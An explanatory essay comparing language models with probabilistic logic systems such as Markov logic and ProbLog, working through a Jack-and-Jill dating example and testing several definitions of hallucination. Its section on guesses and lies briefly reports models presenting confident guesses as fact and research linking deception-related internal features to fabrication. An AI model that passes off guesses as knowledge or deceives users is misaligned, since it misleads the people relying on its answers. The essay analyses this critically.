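# Can probabilistic logic-based knowledge representations avoid the hallucination failures of large language models?

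## How language models and probabilistic logic systems store knowledge and answer questions

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such networks and answer questions by generating text one small piece at a time. A probabilistic logic system stores facts and rules in a knowledge base, written in a formal language that a person can read and edit. The facts or rules carry probabilities or weights, and the system uses them to calculate the probability of the statement a user asks about. Researchers in artificial intelligence have worked on such systems since at least the early 1990s.

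Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they present false or unsupported statements as fact. Some researchers believe a probabilistic logic system cannot do this, because it returns only what it can derive. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what each system stores and how it produces an answer.

*The Quantified Boolean Bayesian Network* (Coppola, 2024) uses a toy universe small enough to check by hand. Jack is lonely with probability 0.3, and Jill is exciting with probability 0.6. Jack likes Jill if he is lonely, she is exciting, or both, and otherwise he does not. Jill likes Jack with probability 0.4, regardless of anything else. They date if and only if they like each other. The question is how likely they are to date.

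### How a language model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of a hundred thousand entries or more. Software cuts the question into tokens and swaps each one for a list of numbers, and these lists pass through many layers of arithmetic. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer lets the numbers at one position draw on the numbers at earlier positions. By the top of the stack, the list for the last token reflects the whole text before it. From that list the network computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

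P(next token is i, given the text so far) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A good model puts nearly all of the probability on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but spreads it over many names after "My favourite city is". The program around the network then picks either the most probable token or a random draw from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network on the longer text. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end of an answer. When the draws are random, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

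The scores depend on the network's parameters, which number in the billions or more and start at random values. For each passage of training text, the training procedure compares the network's predictions with the tokens that actually come next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make those tokens more probable. Developers then train the network further on sample conversations, human preferences and tasks with checkable answers, which makes useful replies more probable. Many current models also write out long reasoning before they answer, and can search the web or run code. The same loop produces the reasoning and the requests to outside tools, since both consist of tokens.

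A language model stores what it learns about Paris as a tendency of the whole network to favour some continuations over others. During training, thousands of passages about Paris each changed a great many parameters slightly, and the same parameters also help predict text about chemistry and football. The knowledge is not spread perfectly evenly, since researchers have found places in some networks where a small change alters the answer to one factual question. But such a change often disturbs other answers too, and the model has no list of facts to consult. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (Coppola, 2026), which is critical of language models, describes their knowledge as implicit in billions of parameters, and this description is widely accepted. The paper also claims that correcting a false belief requires retraining, which is too strong, because a developer can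 instead put the correction into the text that the model reads before it answers, where it works alongside whatever the parameters hold.

### Facts, rules and possible worlds

A knowledge base, by contrast, has an entry for each fact. Domingos (2025), in *Tensor Logic*, explains the basic form with family relations. Parent(Bob, Charlie) is a fact: Bob is a parent of Charlie. "Parent" is a predicate, the name of a relation, and Bob and Charlie are constants, the names of particular objects. A rule uses variables in place of names:

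Ancestor(x, z) ← Ancestor(x, y), Parent(y, z)

The arrow reads as "if" and the comma as "and", so x is an ancestor of z if x is an ancestor of some y who is a parent of z. Suppose the knowledge base also contains Ancestor(Alice, Bob). A program can apply the rule to the known facts, derive Ancestor(Alice, Charlie), and repeat the process until it derives nothing new. This method is called forward chaining. Backward chaining starts from the question. To find out whether Alice is an ancestor of Charlie, the program first looks for a matching fact. When it finds none, it finds a rule whose conclusion matches and looks for facts that satisfy the rule's conditions. Both methods are sound, meaning that they derive only what follows from the stored facts and rules.

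The main point of Domingos's paper is that rules and neural networks are more alike than they look. The relation Sister can be written as a grid of zeros and ones, with a one wherever the row person is a sister of the column person, and Parent can be written the same way. Multiplying the two grids as matrices and turning every positive entry into a one gives the grid for Aunt. A layer of a neural network also multiplies matrices and then applies a simple function to each entry. The difference that matters here is that every row and column in the Parent grid stands for a named person, while a typical number inside a language model doesn't stand for anything that anyone has named.

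For Jack and Jill the predicates are lonely, exciting, likes and dates. A predicate with an open variable, such as lonely(x), is neither true nor false, so, as Coppola stresses, it makes no sense to ask for its probability, as one can for lonely(Jack). Instantiation replaces the variables of a general rule with particular entities. With one Jack and one Jill it yields five statements: lonely(Jack), exciting(Jill), likes(Jack, Jill), likes(Jill, Jack) and dates(Jack, Jill). Ten men and ten women under the same rules yield 320 statements, ten about loneliness, ten about excitement and three for each of the hundred pairs. *Markov logic networks* (Richardson and Domingos, 2006) describes a university department with 12 predicates and 2,707 constants, for which instantiation gave 4,106,841 possible statements, 3,380 of them true according to their database.

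A possible world assigns true or false to each of these statements. In ordinary logic, a knowledge base entails a statement if the statement is true in every world where the whole knowledge base is true. But rules about everyday life are seldom true without exception. Richardson and Domingos observe that in most domains it is very hard to find interesting rules that always hold, and that such rules capture only a fraction of what people know. Probability allows for exceptions by giving each world a number, so that a statement can hold in some worlds and fail in others.

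The toy universe has three independent binary random variables, so eight worlds have a probability above zero. Each world's probability is the product of the probabilities of its three values. For the world in the first row of the table, this is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.072. The rules determine the values in the last two columns.

| Jack is lonely | Jill is exciting | Jill likes Jack | Probability | Jack likes Jill | They date |
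|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.072 | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | 0.108 | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes | 0.048 | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | 0.072 | yes | no |
| no | yes | yes | 0.168 | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no | 0.252 | yes | no |
| no | no | yes | 0.112 | no | no |
| no | no | no | 0.168 | no | no |

Jack likes Jill in the first six rows, whose probabilities add up to 0.72. A quicker way to get this figure is to calculate 1 − 0.7 × 0.4, since he fails to like her only if he is not lonely and she is not exciting. They date in three of the rows, whose probabilities add up to 0.072 + 0.048 + 0.168 = 0.288, which is also 0.72 × 0.4.

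The table works in the other direction as well. Suppose a friend reports that Jack and Jill are dating. That rules out five rows and leaves three, with a total of 0.288. Jack is lonely in two of the three, and these add up to 0.12. The probability that he is lonely, once the report is in, is therefore 0.12 / 0.288, or about 0.42, up from 0.3. This is the posterior, the probability of a statement after the evidence has been taken into account, and the general recipe is the same division:

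P(query, given evidence) = (total probability of the worlds where both hold) / (total probability of the worlds where the evidence holds)

The friend's report also raises the probability that Jill is exciting from 0.6 to about 0.83. If the friend then adds that Jill is exciting, only two rows remain, and the probability that Jack is lonely drops back to 0.3. Jill being exciting is enough to explain why Jack likes her, so their dating is no longer evidence that he is lonely. This effect follows from the division, not from any rule in the knowledge base.

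Exact inference computes the posterior that the stored model implies, without approximation. Here that means reading eight rows. With thirty independent facts, the table would have more than a billion rows, so the amount of computation becomes a problem in its own right, and practical systems look for ways to avoid writing the table out. They also need a compact notation that determines the table. Bayesian networks built from rules, Markov logic and ProbLog each provide one, but they attach the numbers to different parts of the model.

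### Bayesian networks built from rules

A Bayesian network is a graph with one node for each uncertain quantity. Arrows run from each node to the nodes it directly influences, and they never form a circle. Every node comes with a table of its probability for each combination of values of its parents, the nodes with arrows pointing into it. The probability of a whole world is the product of one entry from each table:

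P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Πᵢ P(Xᵢ, given the parents of Xᵢ)

The dating universe needs five nodes. Three of them, lonely(Jack), exciting(Jill) and likes(Jill, Jack), have no parents, and their tables give probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. The node likes(Jack, Jill) has lonely(Jack) and exciting(Jill) as parents, and dates(Jack, Jill) has likes(Jack, Jill) and likes(Jill, Jack). The tables for these last two nodes contain only zeros and ones because the rules are certain.

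An ordinary Bayesian network has a fixed set of nodes, so a modeller must draw a new graph for each family, even if heredity works the same way in all of them. Kersting and De Raedt's *Bayesian Logic Programs* proposed writing the regularity once, as a rule, and instantiating it to generate each graph. In their running example, a person whose parents are not in the model has a height with a mean of 175 cm and a variance of 60, and a child's height has the same variance around the average of the two parents' heights. Each instantiated statement becomes a node, and the rules supply the arrows and their probabilities, so a list of who is whose parent is enough to produce the network for any family.

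Answering one question doesn't require building a Bayesian network for the whole knowledge base. *Generating Bayesian Networks from Probability Logic Knowledge Bases* (2013), the online posting of a 1994 conference paper, describes a procedure that starts from the query and chains backwards through the rules to find paths connecting it to the evidence. The resulting proof tree is the network, and it gives the same probability as the full knowledge base. If the knowledge base covers ten men and ten women, a question about whether one of the men dates one of the women uses only five of the 320 statements. The procedure gives an exact probability only for queries about named individuals. For "everyone is lonely" it can give only an upper bound, since this cannot be more probable than any one person being lonely, and for "someone is lonely" it can give only a lower bound.

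Coppola's system belongs to this family. It builds its graph at the moment of the query and alternates two kinds of node, one that is true when all its inputs are true and one that combines several possible reasons for the same conclusion. In his 2026 paper, Coppola gives the rules themselves a strength, which he ties to everyday words: "always" becomes 0.99, "usually" 0.9 and "sometimes" 0.5. Where several rules support a conclusion, each with strength wᵢ and with conditions that hold with probability P(gᵢ), they combine as

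P(conclusion) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − wᵢ · P(gᵢ))

When both strengths are 1, this calculation gives the earlier 0.72. If Jill being exciting and Jack being lonely each only *usually* make him like her, the probability that he likes her is 1 − (1 − 0.27)(1 − 0.54), or about 0.66, and the probability that they date falls from 0.288 to about 0.27.

### Markov logic

In ordinary logic a world that breaks a single rule is impossible. Markov logic, which Richardson and Domingos introduced, makes such a world less probable instead. A Markov logic network is a list of pairs (Fᵢ, wᵢ), where Fᵢ is a logical formula and wᵢ is a number, its weight. Together with a finite set of named objects, the list gives every possible world x a probability:

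P(x) = (1/Z) · exp( Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(x) )

Here nᵢ(x) is the number of instantiations of Fᵢ that are true in world x, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities of all the worlds add up to 1. One of the formulas in the paper is "friendless people smoke", with a weight of 2.3. Other things being equal, each friendless non-smoker makes a world about ten times (e^2.3) less probable. As all the weights grow towards infinity, the probability of exceptions approaches zero and the model reduces to ordinary logic.

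The dating universe can be written in this form with three soft formulas and two hard ones. The soft formulas are lonely(Jack), with weight ln(0.3/0.7), about −0.85; exciting(Jill), with weight ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41; and likes(Jill, Jack), with weight about −0.41. The hard formulas are the two rules, which hold with certainty, so any world that breaks one has probability zero. This form reproduces every row of the table above, and the answer is again 0.288.

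A weight is not itself a probability, and adding a weighted rule can change probabilities the modeller meant to leave alone. Suppose the modeller drops Jill's excitement and the hard rule about Jack's liking, and replaces them with a single soft rule that if Jack is lonely, he likes Jill, with weight 2.2. A lonely Jack now likes Jill with probability 0.9, as the modeller presumably intended. But the probability that Jack is lonely has fallen from 0.3 to about 0.19, although the modeller has learned nothing new about him. An if-then formula counts as true whenever its condition is false, so every world in which Jack is not lonely satisfies the rule and gets the full weight, while some worlds in which he is lonely do not. Richardson and Domingos write that when formulas share statements, weights and probabilities no longer match one to one. They say a good way to set the weights is to write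 down how often each formula should hold and let a learning algorithm find all the weights together.

A Markov logic network can use a contradictory knowledge base because no world has to satisfy every formula in it. In ordinary logic, such a knowledge base implies every statement. Richardson and Domingos asked four volunteers to write down rules about their university department, and the merged set of 96 formulas was contradictory. The standard version of Markov logic assumes that different names refer to different objects and that the modeller can name every object that exists. Richardson and Domingos explain how to relax both assumptions as long as the number of objects is finite.

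### ProbLog

ProbLog extends Prolog, a programming language in which a program consists of facts and rules. The founding paper, De Raedt, Kimmig and Toivonen's *ProbLog*, gave each clause, whether fact or rule, a probability of belonging to a randomly sampled program. According to *Semantics of Rules with Probabilities*, a page on the project's website, the definition since 2008 has put probabilities only on facts and treated rules as certain. The two approaches can give different answers. For example, a program might include the rule "balls are red" with probability 0.7, and there might be three balls. If the probability belongs to the rule as a whole, the rule is either in the program or out of it, so all three balls are red together with probability 0.7. If each ball has a separate probabilistic fact, all three are red with probability 0.7³, or 0.343. ProbLog can express either reading,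 but the programmer has to know which one is meant.

A probabilistic logic program consists of a finite set of rules that hold with certainty and a finite set of independent probabilistic facts. This modern definition has stayed stable, and *Integrating Belief Domains into Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2025) still uses it. The dating universe is a six-line program of this kind.

```
0.3::lonely(jack).
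0.6::exciting(jill).
0.4::likes(jill, jack).
likes(jack, jill) :- lonely(jack).
likes(jack, jill) :- exciting(jill).
dates(jack, jill) :- likes(jack, jill), likes(jill, jack).
```

Sampling a program means keeping each of the first three lines with its probability p and deleting it otherwise, independently of the others. The probability of a sampled program is the product of p for each fact kept and 1 − p for each fact deleted. *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* (2010) describes the probability of a query as the probability that it "is provable in a randomly sampled logic program". The table lists the eight possible samples, one per row.

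The software finds every proof of the query by backward chaining, rather than going through the samples one at a time, and then computes the probability that at least one proof holds (De Raedt, Kimmig and colleagues, *Probabilistic Inductive Querying Using ProbLog*). This query has two proofs. One uses Jack's loneliness and Jill's liking, with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and the other uses Jill's being exciting and her liking, with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Their sum, 0.36, is too high because it counts twice the world in which Jack is lonely, Jill is exciting and Jill likes Jack. Subtracting that world's probability, 0.072, brings the total back to 0.288. Real applications can have thousands of overlapping proofs, and accounting for the overlaps is the hard part of the computation.

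To reason backwards, a user adds a line of evidence. ProbLog's documentation lists one command to pose a query and another to condition the program on an observation. With dates(jack, jill) as evidence and lonely(jack) as the query, exact inference returns the 0.42 from the table.

Other formalisms can also represent this example, and much of what else ProbLog can. *Probabilistic Horn abduction and Bayesian networks* (Poole, 1993) had already shown that rules plus independent chance hypotheses can represent anything that a Bayesian network with discrete values can, and Richardson and Domingos prove that Markov logic can represent every probability distribution over discrete variables. For a person building a knowledge base, the practical difference is which numbers to supply. A Bayesian network needs a probability table for each node given its parents, Markov logic needs a weight for each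 formula, and ProbLog needs a probability for each independent fact.

### Putting the question to each system

If a user asks a language model "Will Jack and Jill date?" without further information, the network computes a probability distribution over the first token of the answer, then generates the rest one token at a time. The answer may begin with "It depends", a question about who Jack and Jill are, or a mention of the nursery rhyme. If the user includes the five sentences that define the universe, a current model will normally write out the multiplication and give 0.288, and it may run code to calculate it.

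The network's own probabilities are for tokens. Suppose, with invented figures, that it gives "Probably" a probability of 0.45 as the first token and "No" a probability of 0.05. The 0.05 is the chance that the answer starts with "No", not the chance that Jack and Jill stay apart, since "Probably not" and "I doubt it" would express much the same opinion in other tokens. Rephrasing the question would also change all of the figures.

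After a language model answers, the user has the text of the answer and often a written chain of reasoning or a log of searches and code. The user can rerun the code or check a written multiplication line by line, but the written steps may not record everything in the computation that produced them. Some providers also show the token probabilities. If a model's parameters are public, anyone can download and examine them, and researchers have tools that identify some of the concepts active while the model runs, but the model contains no explicit entry such as "lonely(Jack): 0.3".

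A probabilistic logic system needs the question in its own notation, here dates(jack, jill), so a person or another program has to translate it first. If the system uses exact inference, it returns 0.288 each time. Converting that probability to a yes or no requires a separate rule. In the tests in his 2026 paper, Coppola counts anything above 0.5 as a yes and anything below as a no, so the answer here would be no.

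The user can then read the three probabilities and the rules, see what each of the two proofs contributes, and test a change to them. For example, raising the probability that Jill likes Jack from 0.4 to 0.9 makes the answer 0.648. Coppola describes the record behind an answer as a proof tree that leads from the evidence, through named rules, to the conclusion.

The tree starts from stored numbers, which a person may have entered or a program may have estimated from data. For his 2024 experiment, Coppola generated 4,096 random examples from the dating universe and trained his network on them. The network estimated the probability that Jack likes Jill at 0.78, where the calculation by hand gives 0.72, and the probability that each likes the other at 0.31, where the exact figure is 0.288. He attributes the gap to his very simple training method. Someone inspecting the trained network can trace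 how the learned weights produce 0.31, but would have to go back to the examples and the training procedure to find out why the weights have those values.

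## What counts as a hallucination in each kind of system

Coppola's trained network outputs 0.78 where the correct figure is 0.72. Whether this error is a hallucination depends on the definition. Some researchers check an answer against the world, others against a document, the training data or the rest of the answer. They also disagree about whether a true answer can be a hallucination.

### Falsehoods and missing support

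In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. They count any plausible response that contains a falsehood as an error and all other plausible responses, including "I don't know", as valid. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Judging those answers by this definition requires knowing the right date, but not how the model works. A biography with one wrong date counts the same as one with twenty, though Kalai and colleagues grant that degrees of hallucination would be more natural for long answers.

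In an older sense of the word, a hallucination is output that a text supplied to the system does not support. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace this sense to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers working on summaries then separated intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which cannot be verified from the source. If an article reports that a company's revenue missed analysts' expectations, a summary saying that revenue exceeded them contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds the company's correct number of employees, which the article never mentions, contains an extrinsic one. Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" for statements that contradict the training data or external reality, so by their definition the correct number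 is not a hallucination.

They also mention a common rival definition, under which a hallucination is output with no basis in the training data or the prompt. Their mathematical results cover both definitions because they assume that the training data contains no falsehoods, and a false statement can't have a basis in purely true data. But real training data contains falsehoods, and language models repeat some of them. For example, a conspiracy theory that a model picked up from its training data is a factual error, but it has a basis in that data.

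The opposite case is a true statement with no support. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, a survey of the field, call this a procedural hallucination. Write S for the statements in an answer, D for all true statements and X for the training data. An answer is a procedural hallucination if

S ⊆ D, and x ⊭ s for every s in S and every x in X

The symbol ⊭ means that x neither entails s nor provides evidence for it. Li and colleagues include this case because an answer that is right by coincidence gives no reason to trust the next one. But their formula is flawed because it considers training items one at a time. Suppose one document records that Alice is an ancestor of Bob and another that Bob is a parent of Charlie. A model that combines the two to conclude that Alice is an ancestor of Charlie has reasoned soundly, but the formula counts the conclusion as a hallucination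 because neither document alone supports it. The formula is also hard to apply in practice, because developers rarely publish their training data and outsiders can seldom check what it supports.

The survey's general definition is wider still and includes any response outside the set of acceptable answers, even one that only ignores part of the question. If a user asks when Joe Biden took office and whom he defeated, a response that gives only the correct date counts as a "faithfulness hallucination". This definition covers nearly every fault an answer can have, so it is not much use for comparing two kinds of system.

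### Self-contradiction

Some errors can be detected without an outside source. Li and colleagues define a logical inconsistency as a response containing two statements that contradict each other. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (Asher and Bhar, 2024) defines a related failure in terms of probability. A model strongly hallucinates that p, given evidence E, if the probability it assigns to p differs significantly from P(p, given E) under every objective distribution for every way the world could be. A self-contradictory statement is a strong hallucination because no arrangement of the facts would make it true, but a wrong birthday is not, because the person could have been born on that day.

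Their example comes from Llama 2, a language model from 2023. They gave the model the sentences "A young girl rides her bike" and "This little girl is riding her bike", and told it to answer "entailment" if the second sentence could not be false when the first was true. The model wrote that the second sentence could not be false, and then answered "neutral".

Asher and Bhar also offer a proof that language models must strongly hallucinate. Any objective distribution gives p and not-p a total probability of 1. A language model spreads its probability over all possible strings of text, so the sentences for p and not-p total less than 1 if any other string has a nonzero probability. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion follows only if the probability that a model produces a sentence equals its degree of belief in that sentence. A model might produce "It is raining" with probability 0.02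 and "It is not raining" with probability 0.01. The remaining 0.97 is the probability of producing sentences about other things, not a measure of doubt that it is either raining or not raining. Llama 2 did contradict itself, but the proof doesn't establish that every language model will.

A probabilistic logic system with exact inference takes all its probabilities from a single distribution, so they are consistent with each other, but its yes-or-no answers may not be. Suppose that Jill likes Jack with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, and Jack still likes Jill with probability 0.72. They then date with probability 0.72 × 0.6 = 0.432. If the system answers yes only when a probability exceeds 0.5, it will answer that Jack likes Jill, that Jill likes Jack, and that they do not date. These answers contradict the rule that they date if and only if they like each other.

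### Guesses, lies and confabulations

In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a March 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander objects to the word "hallucination" because it makes the failure look like madness. He compares the model to a student taking an exam. A student who doesn't know who invented the cotton gin can write "Thomas Edison", since a small chance of a point is better than none. Few students would invent a whole essay citing a made-up historian, because they would be ashamed to hand it in. Alexander argues that a language model has no shame and is trained by guessing the next token, so it guesses where a student would leave a blank.

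He first planned to call these outputs lies. He takes research in which internal features associated with deception were active while a model was making something up as evidence that the model knows what it is doing. Friends talked him out of the word, arguing that a liar hides a better answer, while the made-up name is the model's best guess.

Several readers of Astral Codex Ten preferred "confabulation" to "hallucination". Psychologists use the word for producing false memories without intending to deceive. One of these readers noted that brain activity can differ between true and false memories even when the person can't tell them apart. An internal difference between a model's true and invented answers is therefore weak evidence that the model knows which is which. Other readers kept "hallucination" because they think a language model doesn't know anything.

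Another reader correctly objected to Alexander's claim that training doesn't punish wrong guesses. Next-token training penalises a model whenever it gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next, so the incentive to guess comes from elsewhere. Kalai and colleagues attribute it partly to the tests that developers use to judge models, most of which give a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score of zero.

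A guess is defined by how the system reached its answer, so unlike a falsehood, it can turn out to be true. Guesses do little harm if the system labels them as guesses, and the complaint is about those presented as knowledge. A language model produces one when it states an uncertain date without qualification. A probabilistic logic system can do the same if it computes a probability of 0.51 and shows the user only "yes".

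### One definition relative to a reference world

Liu and colleagues try to unify the competing senses of hallucination in one definition. They start with a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and is then asked where he lives. It replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher working on summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the text, but a researcher testing general knowledge would not.

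Their solution is to make the evaluator state three things in advance. The reference world model W is whatever settles the truth, and it can be a document, a database, a chessboard or the real world. The view is the part of W that the system can see. The conflict policy P settles which source wins when two disagree. Together they determine a truth function T, which labels each claim c in an answer to the input x as true, false or unknown. An answer y, with claims C(y), hallucinates if and only if

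T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y)

The evaluator chooses the standard of truth, which need not exist inside the system. A language model can be tested against a database that was not in its training data. A knowledge base can be tested against its own contents or against the world, and the two tests may give opposite results.

The definition excludes some errors that it was meant to cover. In one of the paper's examples, a model gives a capital and a population for Freedonia, the fictional country in a Marx Brothers film. The supplied document rules out the capital, so that claim is false and counts as a hallucination. The population is merely unknown, so it does not count. Under the older usage, an unverifiable addition like the population is an "extrinsic hallucination". Li and colleagues also count invented quotations and precise figures with no record behind them as factual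 hallucinations. An evaluator can get the older result by treating whatever the source omits as false, but the definition doesn't require this.

Liu and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for errors in a model's internal picture of the world. They exclude guesses in which a model may represent its uncertainty internally but has learned to sound confident. However, their formula depends only on the claims in the answer, so a wrong birthday counts as a hallucination in either case.

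Probabilities also fit awkwardly. The paper's definition excludes "X is likely true" as too vague to test, and covers "X is 70% likely to be true". But if W contains only the fact that Jack is lonely, or that he is not, there is nothing to compare a probability with. W would have to include probabilities or a long series of similar cases. According to the paper, probabilistic claims may need separate rules, which matters a lot for this comparison because a probabilistic logic system returns probabilities.

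### Coppola's three accounts

Coppola has described hallucination in three ways that do not agree. In the 2024 paper with the dating universe, Coppola writes that a language model can return answers that a human evaluator judges not to be "supported by the training set". In this missing-support sense, the evaluator decides how much support is enough, and an answer that repeats a mistake in the training set does not count as a hallucination.

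Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, gives a formal definition. K is a knowledge base, E is the observed evidence and j is a node in the graph built from K. P_true(j) is the exact posterior of that node given K and E, and b(j) is the belief that the system, or "agent", reports. The agent hallucinates at j if

b(j) ≠ P_true(j)

"True" here means true to the knowledge base, not to the outside world. In the dating universe, a system with no evidence must report 0.288 for dates(Jack, Jill), and reporting 0.3 would be a hallucination. A system that performs exact inference cannot hallucinate in this sense, whatever its knowledge base contains, because P_true(j) is defined as the result of exact inference.

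Taken literally, the formula also counts any deviation from the exact posterior as a hallucination, however small. Coppola tested belief propagation on 100 random versions of the dating graph. This method passes messages along the graph and is exact only on graphs without cycles. Its results differed from the exact posteriors by 0.0036 on average, an error that would seldom matter to a user.

Later in the same paper, Coppola writes that hallucination "is not a wrong answer" but something worse, a token with no corresponding concept in the knowledge base. In his design, each token stands for a node in the graph, and its concept consists of the node's type, its identity and the node it is connected to. The concept does not include the probability attached to the node.

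This contradicts the formal definition. If the system reports 0.9 for dates(Jack, Jill), where the exact posterior is 0.288, that is a hallucination under the formal definition but not under the later account, because the token has a concept. A token with no node in the knowledge base has no concept, so it is a hallucination under the later account, but the formal definition cannot apply to it because it has no posterior. No case is therefore a hallucination under both accounts. Elsewhere Coppola lists wrong weights, wrong routing of information and the absence of a knowledge base as possible causes of hallucination, which suggests that he wants the word to cover both failures. He would then have to give up his claim that a hallucination is not a wrong answer.

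He applies the idea of a missing concept to language models in general. He argues that a model with no declared knowledge base has no finite procedure for verifying its outputs, so there is no fact of the matter about whether they are correct. He concludes that hallucination is the structural consequence of working without concepts, but he also writes that the notion of hallucination isn't well defined for such a model. These claims conflict, because a model can't be said to hallucinate if the notion isn't well defined for it.

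The premise is also hard to accept. Anyone with access to Kalai's birth certificate can check the birthday that a model gives for him, whatever the model does or doesn't contain. A list of questions with an answer key is a finite verification procedure that works on any system that can answer the questions.

### The definitions on four hard cases

**A false entry with a valid derivation.** Suppose someone enters Parent(Bob, Charlie) by mistake, and Charlie is unrelated to Bob's family. From this entry and Ancestor(Alice, Bob), the program derives Ancestor(Alice, Charlie). The derivation is valid but the conclusion is false, so the conclusion is a hallucination by Kalai and colleagues' definition and a factual hallucination by Li and colleagues'. Kalai and colleagues give a database of answers joined to a calculator as an example of a system that never hallucinates, but this holds only if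 every answer in the database is correct.

Most of the other definitions don't count the conclusion as a hallucination, even though it misinforms the user. It agrees with its source, has support, contradicts nothing and isn't a guess. It isn't a strong hallucination, because Alice could have been Charlie's ancestor. It isn't a hallucination under any of Coppola's three accounts either, because the stored data supports it, its posterior given the knowledge base is 1, and the graph has a node for it. The verdict under Liu and colleagues' definition depends on whether the evaluator chose the knowledge base or the world as the reference.

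Suppose a language model with no information about someone's birthday guesses a date and happens to be right. This counts as a hallucination under definitions that require a claim to be supported, including Coppola's from 2024, but not under those that require a falsehood or a contradiction. On Alexander's account, it is still a shameless guess. Coppola's formal definition requires a knowledge base. If the knowledge base treats all 365 dates as equally likely, the posterior for each is 1/365, and stating one of them without qualification is a hallucination even when it is correct. On his account of missing concepts, whether the guess is a hallucination depends only on whether the knowledge base has a node for that birthday.

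A knowledge base can also produce a true conclusion by luck. If Alice is Charlie's ancestor through some other relative, the program's conclusion is true even though its proof uses a false entry. Of these definitions, only Li and colleagues' formula covers this case, because it is applied to items one at a time, though a person who reads the proof might notice the false entry.

Suppose the modeller knew nothing about Jack and entered 0.3 as the probability that he is lonely because the program required a number. The system reports 0.3 that he is lonely and 0.7 that he is not, which is coherent. The 0.3 isn't false whether or not Jack is lonely, so the definitions based on falsehood don't apply. Testing the figure would require finding many men to whom the system gives 0.3 and counting how many are lonely. It isn't a strong hallucination, since 0.3 is the right probability in some possible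 world. Under Coppola's formal definition, it is automatically correct, as 0.9 would have been if the modeller had entered that instead.

Here the modeller guessed the number, and the system only passes it on. Li and colleagues' remark about precise figures with no record behind them covers this case if the system presents the figure as fact. Coppola's 2024 account covers it if support has to come from observations, but not if the entry may count as its own support. A language model that writes "about 30%" on no evidence has the same fault, and there may also be no stored entry for anyone to find and question.

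If Coppola's 4,096 training examples are independent, the share in which Jack likes Jill should typically fall within about 0.007 of 0.72. The network's estimate of 0.78 is more than eight times that distance away, so the training examples almost certainly did not support it. By the 2024 paper's standard, the network gave an unsupported answer, although the paper reporting that answer presents the network as a model without hallucinations. Coppola's simple training method may well explain the error, but under a definition based on support, an unsupported answer is still a hallucination when its cause is known.

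Under his formal definition from 2026, whether the network hallucinates depends on what the knowledge base K contains. If K consists of the rules that generated the examples, the exact posterior is 0.72 and the network hallucinates. If K consists of the weights that the network learned, it does not, because those weights imply 0.78. The definition of Liu and colleagues has the same two outcomes, but they require the evaluator to say which reference applies. The network does not hallucinate under the account of missing concepts, since likes(Jack, Jill) has its node. Nor is there a strong hallucination, because 0.78 is a possible probability. A cut-off of 0.5 hides the error, since both numbers give "yes", but the error would matter to someone who acts only above 0.75.

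The table lists which failures each kind of system can show. It assumes that the probabilistic logic system uses exact inference.

| What counts as a hallucination | Language model | Probabilistic logic system |
|---|---|---|
| A plausible falsehood (Kalai and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, from a false entry or rule |
| A contradiction of the supplied source | Yes | No, if the source is its own knowledge base |
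| An answer without support in the training data (Coppola, 2024) | Yes | Yes, from invented or badly learned numbers |
| Self-contradiction, including strong hallucination (Asher and Bhar) | Yes | Not in its probabilities, but possible in yes-or-no answers |
| A guess presented as fact | Yes | Yes, if the user sees only "yes" or "no" |
| A claim that is false in the chosen reference world (Liu and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, unless the reference is its own knowledge base |
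| A belief that differs from the exact posterior (Coppola, 2026) | Only if someone supplies a knowledge base to check it against | No |
| A token with no concept behind it (Coppola, 2026) | Always, according to Coppola | No |

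## The argument that a probabilistic logic system cannot hallucinate

The argument is short, and its supporters usually give it in a sentence or two. Coppola wrote in 2024 that a system that can explain its reasoning, and returns only answers based on valid reasoning, cannot return answers that its training set does not support. In his February 2026 paper, Coppola adds that every answer comes with a proof, so the system has "no mechanism to hallucinate". Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

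1. The system returns only what it derives from its knowledge base.
2. Its derivations are valid.
3. To hallucinate is to return something that the system's knowledge does not support.
4. Therefore, the system cannot hallucinate.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If the system validly derives every answer from its knowledge base, then its knowledge supports every answer it returns. It therefore cannot hallucinate, in the sense of returning something its knowledge does not support. In a probabilistic logic system the answer is usually a probability, and its derivation is valid if it gives the exact posterior.

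The argument does not rule out factual errors. Suppose a hospital's knowledge base contains the rule that any patient without a recorded penicillin allergy can take penicillin. Jill is allergic, but nobody has recorded it. The system validly derives from its knowledge base that she can take penicillin, which could kill her. To rule out such errors, the argument needs the additional premise that everything in the knowledge base is true. That may be reasonable for the rules of chess or a company's own price list, but not for medicine or history.

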